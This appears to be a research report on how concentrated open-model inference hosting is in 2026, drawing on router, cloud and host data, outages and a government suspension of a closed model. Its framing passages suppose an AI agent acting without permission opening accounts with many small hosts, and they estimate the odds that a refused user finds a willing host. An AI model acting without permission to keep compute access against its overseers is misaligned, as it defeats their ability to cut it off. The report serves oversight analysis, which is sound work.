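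But a stable share could also result from better models or harder selling. Volcano gave its sales staff several times as much credit for selling model access as for selling ordinary cloud services of the same value. 钛媒体 takes Volcano's gross margin of over 55 percent in the first half of 2026 as a sign of how much it can charge for video, though scale could also explain it. And fast-growing companies often lose money even when their costs per unit are competitive.

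Small hosts also kept up with large ones on open models. On AI Ping, most hosts listed popular models within 5 percent of the lab's own price. Li and colleagues estimate that routing about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests among hosts cut their cost by 38 percent compared with Alibaba's official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, text generation was about 90 percent faster on average with routing than on DeepSeek's own service. Some of the low prices may have been subsidised, and AI Ping has an interest in showing that routing is worthwhile.

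PPIO shows that an independent host can grow quickly in this market. It ranked sixth by language-model revenue in the first half of 2026, the only independent host in the ranking, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026). Software wrote that brief from third-party data. By the end of September, PPIO was processing 3.4 trillion tokens a day, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

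Bundling is another proposed reason. A business that already keeps its databases and servers with a cloud company can add a model there without a new contract or security review. KrASIA reports that an AI engineer compared such customers to weekly supermarket shoppers, who usually buy a cup there when they need one. Volcano also lets customers apply discounts earned on language models to video, and it sells tools for building agents that connect to a company's internal systems. Moving an agent to another cloud would mean replacing those connections as well as the model.

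The evidence for bundling is mixed. Alibaba has the larger established cloud business, so bundling should have favoured it, and it leads in language-model revenue in 2026. But Volcano, a newer cloud company, handled far more tokens throughout 2025. IDC reports that buyers in the previous two years chose mainly on price and usually called a model directly, without adapting it. Changing hosts might then take only a few lines of code. IDC expects tools for building agents to become more important, which would strengthen the effect of bundling.

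Tan puts the quality of the model first in *专访火山引擎谭待* (邓, 2026). Seedance supports this view, since customers waited for hours to use it and paid high prices. ByteDance doesn't release the weights of Seedance or Doubao, so customers who want either model have to deal with ByteDance or a company it authorises. Hosts of open models can't lock in customers this way. Scale would also lower the cost of hosting open models, but 23 hosts offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on AI Ping, which suggests that scale alone had not driven out the smaller hosts.

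## Vercel's gateway, and traffic that no router sees

In 2026, open-model traffic on OpenRouter was as concentrated as a market split evenly among 10 to 15 hosts. For China's public clouds, the equivalent number was about three or four. Which figure better describes open-model inference overall depends on how much traffic each dataset misses. Vercel's gateway, another Western router, offers a partial check on OpenRouter's figure, and a few hosts publish totals that include customers who don't use a router.

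Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps for developers, runs a router called AI Gateway. More than 200,000 teams had used it by April 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), the first issue of a monthly report. At first its customers differed a good deal from OpenRouter's. Consumer apps accounted for 63 percent of its tokens in April, and personal assistants had twice the share that coding agents had. On OpenRouter, programming made up nearly half of the tokens in late 2025. By July, coding had become the largest use on Vercel's gateway too.

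Like OpenRouter, Vercel sends a request elsewhere when the first attempt fails. About 3.5 percent of requests in the April data succeeded only because of this rerouting. They accounted for 5.1 percent of tokens, since long requests hit hosts' limits more often.

### From a tenth of tokens to most of them

Open models became the majority on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, some months later than on OpenRouter.

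| Month | Vercel: open models' share of tokens | Vercel: share of spending | OpenRouter: share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | under 10% | | 31% |
| March–April 2026 | 11% (April) | under 4% | 40% (March) |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 60% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | |
| August | 56% | 14% | |
| September | over 70% | | |
| November | | | 73–78% |

The figures for June and July come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Those for December and August come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). On 19 October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70 percent. This was probably the September figure, since Vercel normally publishes each month's data the following month. OpenRouter's shares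 for December and November come from its annual report, *State of AI 2026* (2026), and those for March and June cover its ten largest labs.

Open models' share of Vercel's tokens varies more by day than by month. It was 28.4 percent on 24 June and 62 percent on 22 August, a record at the time, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Free offers on OpenRouter can't be the whole reason for its shift to open models, because Vercel's gateway, which has different customers, went through the same shift. Price probably explains much of the shift on both. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a closed-model token on Vercel's gateway cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-model one in August. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token fell by 23.2 percent that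 month.

Users also changed models readily. Vercel found that three in four of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July had changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. The heaviest users, with over 10 million requests a month, regularly used 35 models on average. If they lose access to one model, they already have code that works with many others.

In June, open models already accounted for 29 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production. Much of the volume must have come from consumer apps and a minority of heavy users.

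DeepSeek became the leading open lab on the gateway between April and June, when its share of tokens rose from less than 1 percent to 22.6 percent. It reached about 25 percent in July. The combined share of Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai fell from about 10 percent in April (calculated by subtraction) to 6 percent in June. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from Google, whose share fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July as consumer apps moved from Google's cheap models to DeepSeek's even cheaper V4 Flash.

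### Why the index can't show who hosted the tokens

Vercel classifies tokens "by provider" and counts DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight providers. All four serve their own models on the gateway. Vercel calls this method conservative. The count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. It also leaves out Xiaomi and Tencent, the two largest open-model hosts on OpenRouter in late August.

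"Provider" here could mean either the company that ran the model or the lab that made it. On the first reading, the 36 percent for July is the traffic of four first-party hosts, and a DeepSeek model running at DeepInfra doesn't count as open. On the second, third-party hosts could have run any part of the 36 percent. Vercel labels its charts as shares by lab, which supports the second reading, but the note on method supports the first.

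Under either reading, DeepSeek had about 69 percent of the open-model tokens counted in July. The Herfindahl index among the four labs is between 0.51 and 0.58, depending on how the other three split the rest, and the effective number of labs is just under two. The effective number of hosts would be the same only if each lab served all the traffic for its own models and nobody else served open models. Neither condition is likely to hold, since third-party hosts had a third of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in August.

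### Other routers

Vercel describes its volume only as "tens of trillions" of tokens a month. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sacra that OpenRouter handled about 250 trillion a month in the summer. If "tens of trillions" means 20 to 100 trillion, Vercel's gateway had between a twelfth and two fifths of OpenRouter's volume.

Asplund distinguishes public services such as these two from gateways that companies run inside their own networks, using software from firms such as Kong. Other products, including the code editor Cursor and the data platform Databricks, now have routing built in. These private and built-in routers may handle a lot of traffic, but they add few points where outsiders could stop it. A company that runs its own gateway decides which requests to pass on.

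Estimates of how much open-model traffic goes through public routers must therefore rely mainly on OpenRouter. Three comparisons give some idea of the share, though each has large gaps.

### OpenRouter compared with the whole market

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter had just under 1 percent of the inference market in 2025. Its volume has grown enormously since then. OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025 and 3,130 trillion in the following year. In the last full week of November 2026 it processed 250 trillion, or about 36 trillion a day. (OpenRouter's own totals don't agree perfectly. The annual report gives 182 trillion for the week of 9 November, while its rankings and host pages gave 211 trillion.)

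If OpenRouter still had 1 percent of the market, the world would be using about 3,600 trillion tokens a day. The totals that some companies publish give a minimum to compare this with:

- ByteDance: over 100 trillion a day
- Tencent's WorkBuddy assistant: over 100 trillion
- Fireworks, an American third-party host: over 40 trillion
- Together, another American third-party host: about 13 trillion

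Adding OpenRouter's 36 trillion brings the total to 289 trillion, of which OpenRouter has 12 percent. OpenRouter's true share must be lower because the list omits OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and most of China's cloud companies.

Figures for March 2026 suggest that it is much lower. China used over 140 trillion tokens a day that month. Asplund writes that OpenRouter's volume had nearly tripled since March, which implies that it was then handling just under 3 trillion a day. That was about 2 percent of China's total, and a smaller share of the world's. OpenRouter has grown about twelvefold since then, and the market has presumably grown more slowly.

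A share below 1 percent is unlikely for the same reason. The market would have had to grow more than 25-fold in a year to keep pace with OpenRouter, but IDC's count for Chinese public clouds grew only about fivefold. A reasonable range for late 2026 is 1 to 12 percent of all tokens.

OpenRouter's share of open-model tokens is probably larger, because its users favour open models. If R is the router's share of all tokens, a is the part of the router's tokens that goes to open models, and b is the same part for the whole market, then:

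router's share of open-model tokens = R × a / b

In the week of 23 November, a was 0.78. Nobody has measured b, open models' share of the world's tokens. If b were one half, the range of 1 to 12 percent would become 2 to 19 percent, and if it were one quarter, 3 to 37 percent.

### Hosts' own totals

A host's stated total can also be compared with the tokens it receives from OpenRouter. Constellation Research reported in August that Fireworks served over 40 trillion tokens a day and Together over 400 trillion a month. Neither was among the 14 largest open-model hosts on OpenRouter on 26 August, so neither can have had more than the 14th host's 221 billion tokens.

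| Host | Stated total per day (trillions) | Most that OpenRouter sent on 26 August (trillions) | OpenRouter's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 40 | 0.22 | at most 0.6% |
| Together | 13 | 0.22 | at most 1.7% |

Fireworks therefore handled about twice as many tokens that day as all of OpenRouter, and almost all of Fireworks' tokens came from customers who reached it without going through OpenRouter.

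The stated totals are marketing figures and aren't always consistent. Together reportedly grew from 30 billion to 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months, a 13,000-fold increase. Thirty billion is implausibly low for an established host and may be a slip for 30 trillion. The size of Fireworks is also unclear. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company announced in early November that it was serving over 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. Lambert treats this as one part of the business and expects the total to be well above 100 trillion a day. But Fireworks had said by August that more than 95 percent of its traffic came from models adapted to customers' own data. If that still held in November, its total could have been as low as 42 trillion a day.

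These two hosts are probably not typical either. Companies with big direct customers have the most reason to advertise their totals. DeepInfra and Wafer, two of the largest third-party hosts on OpenRouter in November, may get a much larger share of their business from it. Some other hosts are small. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that seven hosts from the cryptocurrency industry together processed 226 billion tokens a day in October. That is little more than 1 percent of OpenRouter's volume that month.

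Direct traffic on this scale could change the picture of concentration completely. The next table adds the stated totals of Fireworks and Together to the 10.42 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's 73 open-model hosts on 26 August. The direct sales of the other hosts are unknown, so each row assumes a different amount for every token they received through OpenRouter. (The small overlap between the totals makes no real difference.)

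| Other hosts' direct tokens per OpenRouter token | Total (trillions a day) | OpenRouter's share | Fireworks' share | Effective number of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16% | 63% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 95 | 11% | 42% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 168 | 6% | 24% | 10.6 |

On OpenRouter alone, the effective number that day was 14.8. Even if the other hosts sold ten times as many tokens directly as through OpenRouter, hosting would be more concentrated than it appears in OpenRouter's data. The first row is certainly too extreme, because labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba sell directly to many customers. But none of the rows includes Amazon, Microsoft or Google, any of which could be as large as Fireworks.

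This comparison puts OpenRouter's share of open-model tokens at 6 to 16 percent in August. Counting the anonymous "Stealth" traffic as open would raise the upper end to about 21 percent.

Much of Fireworks' traffic also differs from OpenRouter's because it comes from customers who have adapted open models to their own data. No other host has these adapted weights. If Fireworks refused to serve such a customer, the customer would have to move the weights to another host or repeat the training. Switching to one of the two dozen hosts of a popular DeepSeek model would therefore take this customer longer than it would take someone using the original model.

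### Cloud platforms

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell open models directly to their cloud customers. Lambert thinks Amazon and Microsoft probably handle a lot of open-model traffic but hasn't seen either company report it separately, so outsiders can only guess the size of their open-model business from totals for all models.

Microsoft reported that its Azure cloud processed 100 trillion tokens in one quarter of 2025. OpenRouter averaged about 32 trillion a quarter in the year to November 2025, and estimates of open models' share of its traffic ranged from 21 to 33 percent. OpenRouter therefore handled about 7 to 10 trillion open-model tokens in an average quarter. How that compares with Azure depends on how much of Azure's traffic went to open models.

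| Open models' share of Azure's tokens | Azure's open-model tokens (trillions) | OpenRouter's share of the two companies' open-model tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 87–91% |
| 10% | 10 | 40–51% |
| 30% | 30 | 18–26% |

The first row is conceivable, since Azure is a main seller of OpenAI's closed models. The comparison covers only one cloud, and its range of 18 to 91 percent is too wide to rule out much.

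Including Chinese clouds lowers the estimate considerably. Businesses bought 1,944 trillion tokens from them in 2025, 15 times OpenRouter's volume in roughly the same period. If only a tenth of those tokens went to open models, the Chinese clouds handled 194 trillion open-model tokens, compared with 27 to 42 trillion on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's share of the combined total would then be 12 to 18 percent.

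The second comparison deserves the most weight because it uses figures from the same week and mostly covers open models. Public routers probably carried between 5 and 20 percent of the open-model tokens that hosts served in the second half of 2026. The lower half of that range seems more likely because all three comparisons leave out many clouds and direct customers. If OpenRouter and Vercel both refused to serve someone, that person could still open an account with any host that sells directly, and most of the market's existing traffic would be unaffected.

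### Models on users' own machines

None of these estimates includes people and companies that run open models themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes, for example, how farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model that runs on the handset. A model that small could hardly run a capable agent, though, and the users who can afford machines for larger models are mostly companies.

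Companies' use of open models is easier to document than where they run them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber and Pinterest have moved some work to open models. Uber's most expensive open model cost $0.30 per code review, compared with $0.50 for its cheapest frontier model. Those savings are possible whether Uber owns the machines or pays a host. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open models faster than they start running them themselves, because hosts handle hardware and reliability. The growth of Fireworks and Together supports this prediction for American companies.

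China may be different, because its organisations spend so much on private deployments. But that spending also covers software and labour, so it doesn't show how many tokens the organisations later process.

Researchers can also scan the internet for machines that accept requests for a model. A scan misses every server behind a company firewall, which is where most companies would put one, and it doesn't reveal how busy the visible servers are. Suppose a scan finds 100,000 of them. If each writes 20 tokens a second and works for 1 percent of the day, the total output is:

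100,000 × 20 × 864 seconds = 1.7 billion tokens a day

If each is a data-centre machine that writes 2,000 tokens a second around the clock, the total is:

100,000 × 2,000 × 86,400 seconds = 17 trillion tokens a day

The same count could correspond to totals that differ by a factor of 10,000. The smaller total is trivial, but the larger is about half of OpenRouter's daily volume in late November 2026, even without the input.

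Download counts are also a poor measure of use. A host may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while automated software tests may download the same model every day and never send it a real request. Counts of adapted models have the same weakness. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen. This is good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but many of those models may have had no users beyond the person who made them.

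Surveys can show how many companies run their own models, but not how much they use them. A company that runs one small model to sort emails would give the same answer as one that runs thousands of agents. Self-hosted tokens could be counted only if self-hosters kept logs and shared them, which they have little reason to do.

### How well OpenRouter represents other users

OpenRouter's data omit large contract customers and the labs' own consumer products. Tunguz (2026), an investor, points out that the data also omit traffic sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so OpenRouter's rankings understate the use of frontier models.

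OpenRouter's volume leans heavily towards cheap models. Tunguz looked at the models that made up about 80 percent of the ranked tokens in the week of 10 August. Weighted by use, they scored 23 percent below the best available model on an independent quality index and cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Langfuse (2025), whose software records developers' calls to models, provides a comparison from outside the routers. In the market shares it observed in September 2025, OpenAI had 55.3 percent, Google 13.1 percent and Anthropic 7.3 percent, which left 24.3 percent for all other labs, open and closed. Open models' share was therefore probably no more than about a quarter, which is close to the 21 percent that Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter from May to September. But OpenAI was not nearly as dominant in the router data. It had only 13 percent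 of tokens on Vercel's gateway the following April. Its share in Langfuse's data was falling fast, but it would have had to fall by about three-quarters in seven months to reach that level.

The two routers also differed from each other in spring 2026. Anthropic had 26 percent of Vercel's tokens in April and about 12 percent of OpenRouter's. Open models had 11 percent on Vercel's gateway but had already reached 40 percent on OpenRouter in March. An estimate of Vercel's open-model share based on OpenRouter's would have been three or four times too high that spring. By autumn the same method would have worked well, since open models had over 70 percent on both.

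OpenRouter's data are more reliable on which hosts exist than on how large they are. OpenRouter listed 131 hosts in November 2026, up from 78 a year earlier, so it now covers many of the companies that offer open models to the public. Its host shares are much weaker evidence about the wider market, because a company as large as Fireworks didn't make the top 14.

OpenRouter's unusual users are partly an advantage for the narrower question of who could cut off an AI agent. To separate agents from people, OpenRouter scores each account key on seven signals, such as how often it uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that behaved like agents sent 79 percent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025, though they made only 21 percent of requests. In October their average request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for keys that behaved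 like people.

Most of those agents do ordinary work for paying customers. But an agent acting without permission, or a person misusing one, would find it easier to open an account online than to negotiate a contract with a cloud company. Such a user would have roughly the same choice of hosts as OpenRouter's customers, including hosts that handle very little of the world's traffic.

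## When access is lost: outages, departures and a government suspension

A company that refuses service can interrupt at most its own share of traffic. The lasting loss is smaller if users switch to other providers, but token shares don't measure how many would. Several episodes give some evidence: OpenRouter failed twice in February 2026, two hosts' traffic on it collapsed in November, and the US government had a closed model withdrawn for 19 days in June. None of these was an attempt to cut off one particular user. A user cut off alone would have found the other hosts no busier than usual.

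### OpenRouter's outages in February 2026

OpenRouter's two February outages both happened before requests reached a host. To check account keys quickly, OpenRouter keeps recently used ones in a cache run by an outside supplier. On 17 February the cache lost its connections to OpenRouter's database and began returning errors, according to OpenRouter's incident report (2026). When the cache recovered it was empty, so every request needed a database search, and the database couldn't keep up. The same thing happened two days later.

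| Period (UTC) | Length | Requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February, 5:27–5:40 | 13 minutes | about 20% |
| 17 February, 5:40–6:05 | 25 minutes | 80–90% |
| 19 February, 7:36–7:42 | 6 minutes | some |
| 19 February, 7:42–8:11 | 29 minutes | nearly all |

If requests arrived at a steady rate, the first outage lost 59 to 66 percent of them over 38 minutes. The second lasted 35 minutes and probably lost more than three quarters of its requests.

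OpenRouter's long list of hosts did not help, because the router retries a request at another host only after it has accepted the user's key. But nothing in the report suggests that the hosts had failed, so users with an account at a host could have called it directly. Users whose only key came from OpenRouter would have had to open an account with a host or wait. Most of them presumably waited the half hour, though only the hosts could see how many users switched to calling them directly.

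The error messages made switching less likely. Many users received a "User not found" error, which normally indicates a bad key, and some spent the outage checking their own settings. Programs often don't retry after that error. OpenRouter has since replaced it with one that means the service is unavailable.

OpenRouter's engineers initially blamed the first failure on a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with requests, because one was under way at the time. They strengthened their defences against the attack and identified the real cause only when the cache failed again without one. They then limited how fast requests could reach the database after a cache failure.

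The longer incidents later that year mostly did not affect inference. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History* (2026), which copies incidents from OpenRouter's status page, describes failures lasting one to three hours in video generation, the website and a data service. For four minutes on 28 August, Anthropic and OpenAI models returned more "too many requests" errors than usual. OpenRouter's *Scheduled Database Maintenance* reports that inference kept running through half an hour of database work on 5 July, though planned work is an easier test than a sudden failure.

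A failure as bad as February's could now affect more people, because OpenRouter began powering inference on Hugging Face on 16 November, according to Releasebot's *AI/ML Infrastructure Release Notes* (2026). Someone who kept a Hugging Face account as a backup for OpenRouter might lose both at once.

### AtlasCloud's disappearance

In the week to 27 November, AtlasCloud's traffic on OpenRouter fell by 100 percent and StepFun's by 99.4 percent, according to Vantage. AtlasCloud is a third-party host, and StepFun is a Chinese lab that serves its own models.

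AtlasCloud had about 0.4 percent of OpenRouter's tokens before the fall, or roughly 0.2 trillion a day. On 11 October, 76 percent of its tokens came from one free model, Dots3-Note Preview, according to Vantage's breakdown. The free listing was due to close on 31 December. Enterprise DNA's *Dots3-Note Preview (free)* (2026), an automated directory entry, gives 24 November as the date the listing was last found in OpenRouter's catalogue.

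The end of a free offer would explain most, but not all, of the lost volume. OpenRouter's *AtlasCloud* (2026) lists 31 AtlasCloud models on OpenRouter in early November. Traffic fell by 100 percent, so the paid models lost theirs too. Either AtlasCloud stopped taking OpenRouter's requests or OpenRouter stopped sending them. The public data don't show why, or whether the break was permanent.

The effect on users depended on the model. Seven of the 31 were DeepSeek models, including the September release of V4.1 Flash, which had 25 hosts. OpenRouter would have sent requests for it to another host, and many users may not have noticed. Other hosts had room for these requests. DeepInfra alone added about a trillion tokens a day that week, five times AtlasCloud's entire volume, although that growth doesn't show where AtlasCloud's customers went.

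Users of Dots3-Note Preview had no such replacement. AtlasCloud was its only host on OpenRouter, according to OpenRouter's *Dots Studio* (2026). This made the model less reliable even before the listing vanished, because OpenRouter could have retried some failed requests elsewhere if the model had had several hosts. Over three days around the start of November, it was always reachable, but its availability, which counts errors and empty answers as failures, was 97.6 percent.

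Most of the affected traffic came from the coding agent Kilo Code, which had sent the model 2.09 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as the next app. Its users could switch to another model, but to keep this one they needed a host outside OpenRouter or their own machines. The *dots3-note Preview* page from the developer, Dots Studio, gives the commands for running it. The model has 280 billion parameters, about as many as the first V4 Flash, so another host could have offered it without unusual equipment. Other companies were allowed to replace AtlasCloud because the weights were open, but they may have had little reason to host a free preview.

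### StepFun's swings

StepFun stayed on OpenRouter, and OpenRouter's *StepFun* (2026) shows that it added a new flagship model, Step 5, on 30 November. The 99.4 percent fall compares one of its better days with one of its worst. Vantage's daily counts show 243 billion tokens on 20 November, 483 billion on the 24th, 2.4 billion on the 25th, 481 billion on the 26th and 1.4 billion on the 27th. Vantage's estimates of revenue per token suggest that nearly all the volume on the busy days came from the preview version of Step 5. StepFun may have been interrupting the preview while it prepared the final release, or one large customer may have been using it intermittently.

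An earlier collapse in StepFun's traffic is more informative because it involved far more tokens. In mid-October StepFun briefly accounted for 14 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, then lost almost all of them within three days. The table's last column shows the tokens on the rest of the platform, calculated by inferring OpenRouter's total from StepFun's share and subtracting StepFun's tokens.

| Date | StepFun (trillions) | StepFun's share | All other hosts (trillions) |
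|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | 2.97 | 11.3% | 23.3 |
| 14 October | 3.74 | 14.2% | 22.6 |
| 15 October | 1.32 | 5.4% | 23.1 |
| 16 October | 0.18 | 0.8% | 21–23 |
| 20 October | 0.56 | 2.0% | 27–28 |

(The last two rows are ranges because the published shares are rounded.)

StepFun's daily volume fell by more than 3.5 trillion tokens between 14 and 16 October, but the other hosts handled about as much as before. If StepFun's customers had moved immediately to other models on OpenRouter, the last column should have risen to about 26 trillion. It reached that level by 20 October, but DeepSeek had released a new version of V4.1 Flash on the 17th, which could account for much of the increase.

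Some customers may have followed the model to another host. NVIDIA's *Stepfun ai* (2026) lists the Step 5 preview as a free service on Nvidia's site, last updated on 15 October, the day the fall began. The page shows 22 million calls in 30 days. If each call used 86,200 tokens, the average for an agent request on OpenRouter that month, the total would be 1.9 trillion tokens, or 0.06 trillion a day, which is under 2 percent of what StepFun lost.

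Most of the traffic therefore seems to have stopped for at least a few days, or moved somewhere that OpenRouter's data don't cover, such as StepFun's own service. Perhaps much of it was testing that nobody needed to continue. Tencent's fall in November doesn't help decide between these explanations, since it may have been a counting error.

### Suppliers that hosts share

Several hosts can fail together if they depend on the same company. Cloudflare, for example, carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a faulty database query in its system for limiting bots crashed large parts of the internet for a few hours and took ChatGPT down, as Lawler reported in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday’s outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT*. OpenAI's notices from that day, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), attribute about three hours of trouble to a third-party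 supplier. Neither account names an open-model host that failed. The outage shows that a network supplier can interrupt a very large AI service, but it isn't evidence that many open-model hosts share a supplier.

The clearest sign that hosts share a supplier is on the home page of Latitude.sh, which rents out servers with graphics processors. The page, *The global AI enabler cloud*, lists Together, Baseten and Prime Intellect among the company's customers, and all three are hosts on OpenRouter. If they ran all their models on Latitude.sh's machines, the company could take all three offline by ending their leases. But the page doesn't show how many machines each one rents or whether it uses them for inference, and large hosts may well rent from several companies. The overlap shows that the three aren't fully independent, but not how much they would lose if Latitude.sh cut them off.

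OpenRouter's list of hosts on 1 May had 67 names. Two belong to Google and one is the anonymous Stealth label, so the list contained at most 65 separate companies. The number of independent hosts was lower if any of the others rented the same machines or passed requests to one another.

AtlasCloud may send some requests on to other companies. Promptfoo's *Atlas Cloud*, a guide for software testers, describes it as an "aggregation platform" that offers more than 300 models through one key. If AtlasCloud does forward requests, it adds a name to a model's list of hosts without adding any machines. Such a reseller would help a user whom every other host has refused only if the company behind it couldn't tell who the user was.

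On 1 March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models began to fail on AurInfer Labs, a small gateway. Within 20 minutes the company had redirected requests to a different model, and it then waited for its upstream provider to recover, according to Pingoru's *AurInfer Labs incident* (2026). Service returned to normal 36 minutes after the first notice. Other companies could legally host the same weights, so the switch to a different model suggests that AurInfer had no second supplier ready for GPT-OSS.

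OpenRouter's February outages had a similar cause one step earlier in the chain. Problems at a single caching supplier made every host unreachable through OpenRouter, although the hosts' machines were still running. Neither a count of hosts nor a list of the data centres they rent would have revealed that dependence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, a closed model that was then one of the company's two most advanced. Anthropic restored it on 1 July.

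Having several sellers doesn't protect users of a closed model from such an order. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, but Demirer and colleagues point out that the lab still controls access terms and prices. An order to Anthropic therefore removes the model from all four sellers.

Something like the opposite happened with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October, when DeepSeek had dropped the September release but two dozen other hosts still offered it. DeepSeek didn't want to suppress the model, but it couldn't have made those hosts stop if it had. The first V4 Flash came with the permissive MIT licence, and copies of the weights would remain on other companies' machines even if the original download disappeared.

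A government could try to reach many hosts with one rule instead of separate orders. American hosts would probably comply, and they make up much of the market. In OpenRouter's list of 1 May, 37 of the 67 names carry an American flag, 15 carry the flags of seven other countries, and 15 have none. OpenRouter is also an American company, so a rule could make it delist a model everywhere. Users would then have to open an account directly with a foreign host, or rent machines and run the weights themselves. An American rule could interrupt a large part of a model's traffic on the day it took effect, but it couldn't remove the model the way the order to Anthropic did.

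### What happened to Fable 5's customers

In July, Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, according to Vercel, and the model soon made up 13.2 percent of all spending there. But Vercel also reports that nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July had not used it before.

Most of the original customers probably switched to another model and stayed there, but the figure doesn't prove it, because Vercel doesn't say how many teams used Fable 5 before the suspension. If the number was the same in July, only a tenth of the original teams came back. The published facts would also fit if July had five times as many teams, in which case half of the original ones came back and the average team used the model only a fifth as much as before.

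Teams on this gateway were changing models quickly anyway. In July, 81 percent of tokens ran on models the gateway had not offered six months earlier. Three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their model mix between June and July, and Vercel says switching takes one line of code. Some of Fable 5's customers would probably have moved on within weeks even without the suspension.

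### Why most customers still rely on one model

Evidence from Microsoft's Azure cloud seems to point the other way. In mid-2025 just over half of the firms there used a single model in a given month, down from more than three quarters two years earlier. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models put over 90 percent of their use on one, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15 percent. They interpret this as firms experimenting with other models rather than relying on them.

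The two findings are compatible, because a firm can put 95 percent of its work on one model in June and 95 percent on another in July. Vercel's figures track changes in how customers divided their use, while the Azure figures cover only one point in time. The customers also differ. Most of the Azure data concern OpenAI's models, and a firm that bought them through a large cloud contract is less free to switch than a developer who chose a gateway partly because it makes switching easy.

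Customers can switch quickly between very similar models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other leading models hardly changed. But demand for Claude 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet followed, so some customers preferred to keep a model that already worked. These customers still had access to the older model, and those who switched moved to a better one from the same lab, which is easier than replacing a model that has disappeared.

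A firm with nearly all its work on one open model is better placed than these figures suggest if that model has many hosts. It can switch hosts without rewriting its instructions for a different model. It still needs a second account, or a router that has not refused it, and needs to check that the new host runs the model well. An ordinary firm may not switch for a 38-minute outage. It probably would if the loss lasted as long as Fable 5's suspension, and a contract that required constant service would give it reason to prepare.

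Preparing for a loss of access can take as little as a day. On the morning of 7 April 2026, Sanctum, a privately run AI system, sent all its model requests through OpenRouter. After that day's changes, logged in Sanctum's *2026-04-07* (2026), it had "five independent provider paths" and would try them in turn if one failed. A minor problem prompted the work. OpenRouter had renamed or removed some models, so several of Sanctum's settings pointed to names that no longer existed. Someone who expected a ban would have a much stronger motive to do the same.

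Such a user needs only one host to accept them. If each host of a model refused the user with probability p, independently of the others, all n hosts would refuse with probability pⁿ. With 25 hosts and a 90 percent chance of refusal at each, that is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance of refusal at each, the user would still find a willing host about 22 percent of the time. Real refusals wouldn't be independent, because hosts might share a list of banned users, obey the same law or rent from the same supplier. If those ties made the 25 hosts behave like five independent ones, a 90 percent chance of refusal at each would shut the user out 59 percent of the time.
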